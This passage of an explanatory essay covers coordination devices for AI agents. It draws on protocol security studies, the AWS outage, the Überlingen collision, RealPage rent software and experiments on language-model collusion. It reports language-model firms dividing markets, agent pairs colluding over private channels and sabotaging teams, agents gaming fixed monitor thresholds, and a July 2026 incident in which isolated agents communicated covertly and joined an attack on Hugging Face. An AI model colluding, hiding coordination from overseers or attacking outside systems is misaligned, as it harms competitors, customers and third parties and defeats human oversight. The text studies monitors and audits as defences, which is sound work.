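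Comparative studies have found problems in other protocols too. Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025), in *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols*, checked three of them for 14 kinds of vulnerability. They tested CORAL, a protocol with built-in blockchain payments, and IBM's ACP, but judged A2A only from earlier publications. CORAL's design was sound, but its public software did not properly control who could connect or what they could do. ACP made message signatures optional, and tests without signatures found tampering and data leaks. Because the study did not test A2A, it cannot establish which of the three is safest.

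*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) identifies twelve risks across MCP, A2A, Agora and ANP that arise when developers set up, run or update a system. It points out that Agora's design assumes cooperative agents and does not define what an attacker might do. Two rival firms that used Agora to write down a rule for their pool would have to define that themselves.

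### When every agent's device fails at once

A device can also fail without an attacker. On the night of 19 October 2025, Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power to a large part of the internet, lost a central database service in its Northern Virginia region. According to Amazon, the trouble began in the software that keeps the database's network address up to date. Three copies of an updating program ran independently so that the others could continue if one failed. One copy fell behind and wrote an old plan for the address over a newer one. Another copy, which was clearing out old plans, then deleted that plan, leaving the database without a working address. Engineers had to restore the address by hand.

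Clients could not reach the database for just under three hours, but some of Amazon's other services took about 14 hours to recover. While the database was unreachable, the system that manages Amazon's servers lost contact with many of them. When the database came back, the system tried to reconnect to all of them at once, and its requests expired faster than it could complete them. Snapchat, Signal and Lloyds Bank were among the services affected.

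The problem was much like the one with the Claude agents that fixed the same compiler bug and overwrote each other's changes. Amazon's three copies shared a goal, but nothing settled which of them should write last. Each copy checked that its plan was newer than the one in place, but the slow copy's check was out of date by the time it wrote its plan. Running three copies protected Amazon against a broken machine, but not against a flaw that all three shared.

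A shared device is riskier than its average performance suggests. Suppose 100 pairs of firms each share a computing pool, and a mediator yields on behalf of both firms in each pair. Each firm gets 6 when the mediator works, which is 99% of the time. The agents have no fallback, so when the mediator is down, both claim, the pool jams, and each firm gets 0. Each firm averages 0.99 × 6 = 5.94, well above the 4.67 it would get at the mixed equilibrium without a mediator. This average is the same whether each pair has its own mediator or all the pairs use one, but if they all use one, its failure jams all 100 pools at once.

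| | 100 independent mediators | One shared mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff per firm | 5.94 | 5.94 |
| Average number of jammed pools | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one pool jams | 63% | 1% |
| Chance that ten or more jam | about 1 in 13 million | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 jam | practically zero | 1% |

With independent mediators, a firm whose pool has jammed can almost always move an urgent job elsewhere, but it can't if the mediator is shared, because all 100 pools jam at once. If the firms use the pools round the clock, they lose about 88 hours a year this way.

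Agents may also need several services at once. If a deal requires a registry, a login service, a mediator and the pool's scheduler, and each works 99% of the time independently of the others, all four are available only 96% of the time.

The best safeguard is a fallback that the firms agree on in advance. If both agents return to the mixed equilibrium whenever the mediator is down, each firm's average rises only from 5.94 to 5.99, but an outage of the shared mediator jams about 11 of the 100 pools instead of all of them.

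The choice of fallback affects the agents' incentives. If the firms took turns during outages, no pool would jam. But the firm whose turn it was would get 7, more than the 6 it gets from a working mediator, so it would have a reason to cause or fake an outage. At the mixed equilibrium each firm gets less than 6, so neither has a reason to do this.

The agents must also switch to the fallback at the same time. They could watch for a signal that the mediator sends every minute and switch when it stops, but one agent may miss a signal that the other receives. Two parties who communicate over an unreliable channel cannot become certain that they will act together, however many confirmations they exchange. A fallback should therefore do little damage if only one agent uses it.

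### Two devices that disagree

A second device can back up the first only if agents know which one to follow. On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev Tu-154 carrying many schoolchildren were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both aircraft had TCAS, a system that detects approaching aircraft and advises the crew to climb or descend. TCAS solves the splitting problem of two aircraft on a collision course well, because the two units exchange messages so that one crew climbs and the other descends. If both units pick the same direction, the aircraft with the higher identification number reverses its choice.

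The air traffic controller in Zürich, who was covering two workstations alone, noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, TCAS advised the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, the Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, and both aircraft descended. They collided about half a minute later, killing all 71 people on board.

The aircraft would probably have stayed apart if both crews had followed the same source, whether TCAS or the controller. The controller did not know what TCAS had advised, and he repeated his instruction. German investigators found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. Some of the guidance for the Tupolev's crew described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control.

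The same thing can happen to the two firms. Suppose each agent follows a fair coin, but A's agent uses one coin service and B's agent uses another, and both services work correctly. All four combinations of actions are then equally likely, and each firm averages (0 + 7 + 2 + 6)/4 = 3.75. This is less than both the 4.5 they would get from a single shared coin and the 4.67 they could get with no device.

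In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel, changed its procedures to require pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller tells them something different, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports advice from TCAS, the controller must stop giving that aircraft instructions that would change its path. The second requirement matters as much as the first because it keeps the pilot from receiving conflicting instructions.

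It made sense to give TCAS precedence because it coordinates the two aircraft directly and updates faster than a controller's radar screen. A later version of its software reverses its advice if the two aircraft keep moving in the same direction, so it no longer relies entirely on both crews obeying.

Two firms could likewise rank their devices and set each one to send no signal while a higher-ranked one is working. They also need a rule for human overrides. A manager who orders firm A's agent to ignore the mediator is in the same position as the Zürich controller, so the order should reach firm B's agent before either agent acts.

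### Coordinating against outsiders

A remedy that works perfectly for the agents may harm someone else. Suppose the pool's operator sells each night's capacity in a second-price auction. As in the earlier bidding example, both firms bid 5 and each ends up with 2.

Now the firms toss a coin before the auction. The winner bids 5 and the other bids nothing. The price falls to zero, and each firm averages 4.5. Neither firm gains by cheating, because the loser of the toss would have to outbid 5 and would then pay 5, leaving it with the same 2. The same coin toss earlier kept the pool from jamming and gave the firms the same benefit, but now the operator loses 5 every night. The obedience inequalities contain only the payoffs of the agents that receive advice, so they can't be used to tell the two uses apart.

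The best-known real case concerns rents. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that gives landlords daily rent recommendations (Fortune, 2025). Prosecutors say the software used data that competing landlords would normally keep from each other. According to the Illinois Attorney General's press release *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026), landlords supplied their rents, discounts and upcoming vacancies. RealPage then allegedly used several methods to get property managers to accept its suggestions automatically.

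If these allegations are right, the software worked as a correlation device. A landlord that expects its rivals to follow similar advice has less reason to fear that they will undercut it, so the software did not have to force anyone. When the Justice Department announced its lawsuit against RealPage, Merrick Garland, then the attorney general, rejected software as a legal defense: "Using software as the sharing mechanism does not immunize this scheme".

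RealPage and the department announced a settlement in November 2025. RealPage must stop using competitors' nonpublic information to set rents, and Real Estate News (2025) listed the other main terms:

- RealPage may not train its models on data from active leases.
- Its geographic models may not cover areas smaller than a state.
- It must remove or redesign features that limit price cuts.
- It must stop surveying the market for competitively sensitive information.

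RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing. A judge in North Carolina has since approved the settlement, WSOC-TV reported. The terms let RealPage keep recommending rents but restrict what it can know about competitors and how strongly it can hold prices up. These restrictions would be a useful starting point for rules on AI mediators.

Other cases continue. Around the start of October 2026, a court refused to dismiss the lawsuit by Illinois and eight other states. A federal court in Tennessee approved nearly $360 million in settlements between renters and the companies they had sued (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The defendants in that case deny wrongdoing, and the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, states that the court has not decided who is right.

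New York has passed a law against using software to fix rents, but RealPage won a preliminary injunction against it. The state has asked the court to reconsider (Law360, *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction*). In the District of Columbia, a judge cancelled the trial date of 29 March 2027 (Law360, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*). None of these cases has produced a final ruling on whether the software broke the law.

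### Sellers under public rules

AI sellers may be able to collude without a shared pricing service such as RealPage. In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), pairs of language models ran two firms that sold the same two products. In each round, each firm chose how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The models could see past results and keep notes, but they could not message each other. They could still collude by dividing the market, with each firm largely leaving one product to the other.

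The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the models tried to maximise profit. In the second, their prompts also banned collusion. In the third, a program watched each firm's public output for signs of market division and followed a published set of rules. It first issued a warning, then fined the firm 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and could finally suspend it from the market. Firms could earn back good standing, and the program recorded each decision in a log that nobody could alter.

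Each condition had 90 runs, with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash playing against copies of themselves and against each other. The collusion score runs from 0 to 4 and measures how far the firms' specialisation and the concentration of each product's market exceeded their levels at the Nash equilibrium.

| | No rules | Written ban | Published rules with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion (score of 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
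| Score of 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Combined profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The ban made little difference overall, and copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it (3.60 against 2.93). Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the contrast with a condition for deterrence:

p × S ≥ extra profit from colluding,

where p is the chance that the program detects collusion and S is the cost of the resulting sanctions. If colluding brings in an extra 100 and the program catches half of all cases, the sanctions have to cost at least 200. A written ban with no enforcement has a p of zero.

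The threat of sanctions alone did not stop the models, however. The program sanctioned at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. The first sanction came, on average, around round five. The models seem to have changed their behaviour largely after being sanctioned, so the program would be a poor safeguard in a market where the first few rounds do lasting harm.

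The results may also overstate the benefit. The program and the collusion score both rely on measures of specialisation and concentration, so a firm that learned to stay just below the program's limits would look more competitive in the results. The researchers acknowledge that agents might exploit fixed thresholds in this way. They also tested only two firms at a time.

### A private channel inside a team

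Agents that are supposed to work for one user can also collude. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied teams of language-model agents that share a goal, such as dividing up software tasks or scheduling hospital patients. They gave two members a private channel and checked whether the pair began to favour itself. One measure was the pair's advantage, which is how much less the two agents fell short of their own best results than the rest of the team did. The other was a score from 0 to 5 that GPT-5.4 gave after reading the messages.

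When the agents' instructions did not mention collusion, the pair's advantage rose in 11 of 19 models, but about half would show some rise by chance if the channel had no effect. The average rise across all models, 0.31, was not statistically significant, though the score for collusive messages rose significantly, by 0.51 points. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own joint reward, its advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models.

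Nakamura and colleagues call the combination of scheming messages and harmless actions "collusion on paper". Even the messages may be more innocent than the term suggests. In the paper's example of unprompted collusion, one agent tells the other, "Let's avoid duplicates and cover more ground!", as a good teammate would to solve a splitting problem. The study also cannot separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having another channel.

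In a larger follow-up with GPT-4.1 mini, a private channel significantly increased the pair's advantage, by 2.18. But the researchers chose that model because it had already shown a large effect, so the result is weak evidence about models in general.

In the hospital task, one agent controlled the supplies that all departments needed. A coalition told to sabotage the team did more damage if it included this agent. A mediator has a similar position, because it controls the one thing that every client needs.

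Nakamura and colleagues cite stronger evidence, from outside the laboratory, that a channel can turn agents against outsiders. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated a July 2026 incident and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### How well do the safeguards work?

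The reasoning for fallbacks is the clearest, but there is little direct evidence from AI agents to support it. The mediator never broke down in the tests with language models, so nobody knows whether the agents would have switched smoothly to another plan. Experimenters could easily test this by turning the mediator off halfway through.

The evidence for letting agents opt out is somewhat better. In the restaurant simulation by McAleer and colleagues, diners who could refuse a badly informed mediator did much better than diners under a central planner. People in Duffy and Feltovich's experiment also learned to disregard a device whose advice was not in their interest.

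Opting out can also cause problems. With three or more agents, one may leave just to benefit from the others' cooperation. An agent that leaves without telling the others can cause the collision the device was meant to prevent. It is safer to let agents withdraw between rounds, with notice, than in the middle of one.

Using several providers helps only to the extent that they fail independently. Two independent mediators that each work 99% of the time are down at the same time for under an hour a year. If one outage in ten hits both, perhaps because they use the same cloud region, they are both down for about nine hours a year. Buying models from different makers does not prevent collusion. In the market experiment, mixed pairs with no rules had average collusion scores of 2.93 to 3.60, while pairs of the same model scored 2.80 to 3.20.

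Audits have the most direct experimental support. Nakamura and colleagues had a model read the private channel and post any collusive plans where the whole team could see them. The agents were instances of GPT-5.4 mini instructed to collude. Over 40 paired runs, the audit reduced the colluding pair's advantage from 3.80 to 0.42.

In a separate test, adversaries spread a false claim about when a colleague was free. Giving every agent a trustworthy record of the colleague's availability reduced the share of cases in which agents believed the claim from 20% (8 of 40) to zero. Real teams will not always have such a record.

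The monitor in the first experiment exposed the plan while the agents could still react, and the market study combined its log with fines, so neither experiment tests the effect of keeping a record alone. Publishing a record can make collusion easier. In 1993, Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual concrete makers actually charged, hoping to encourage competition. Prices rose by 15 to 20% within a year, probably because each firm could see whether its rivals were undercutting it. An audit record of competing agents should therefore go to an auditor who can act on it, not directly to the competitors.
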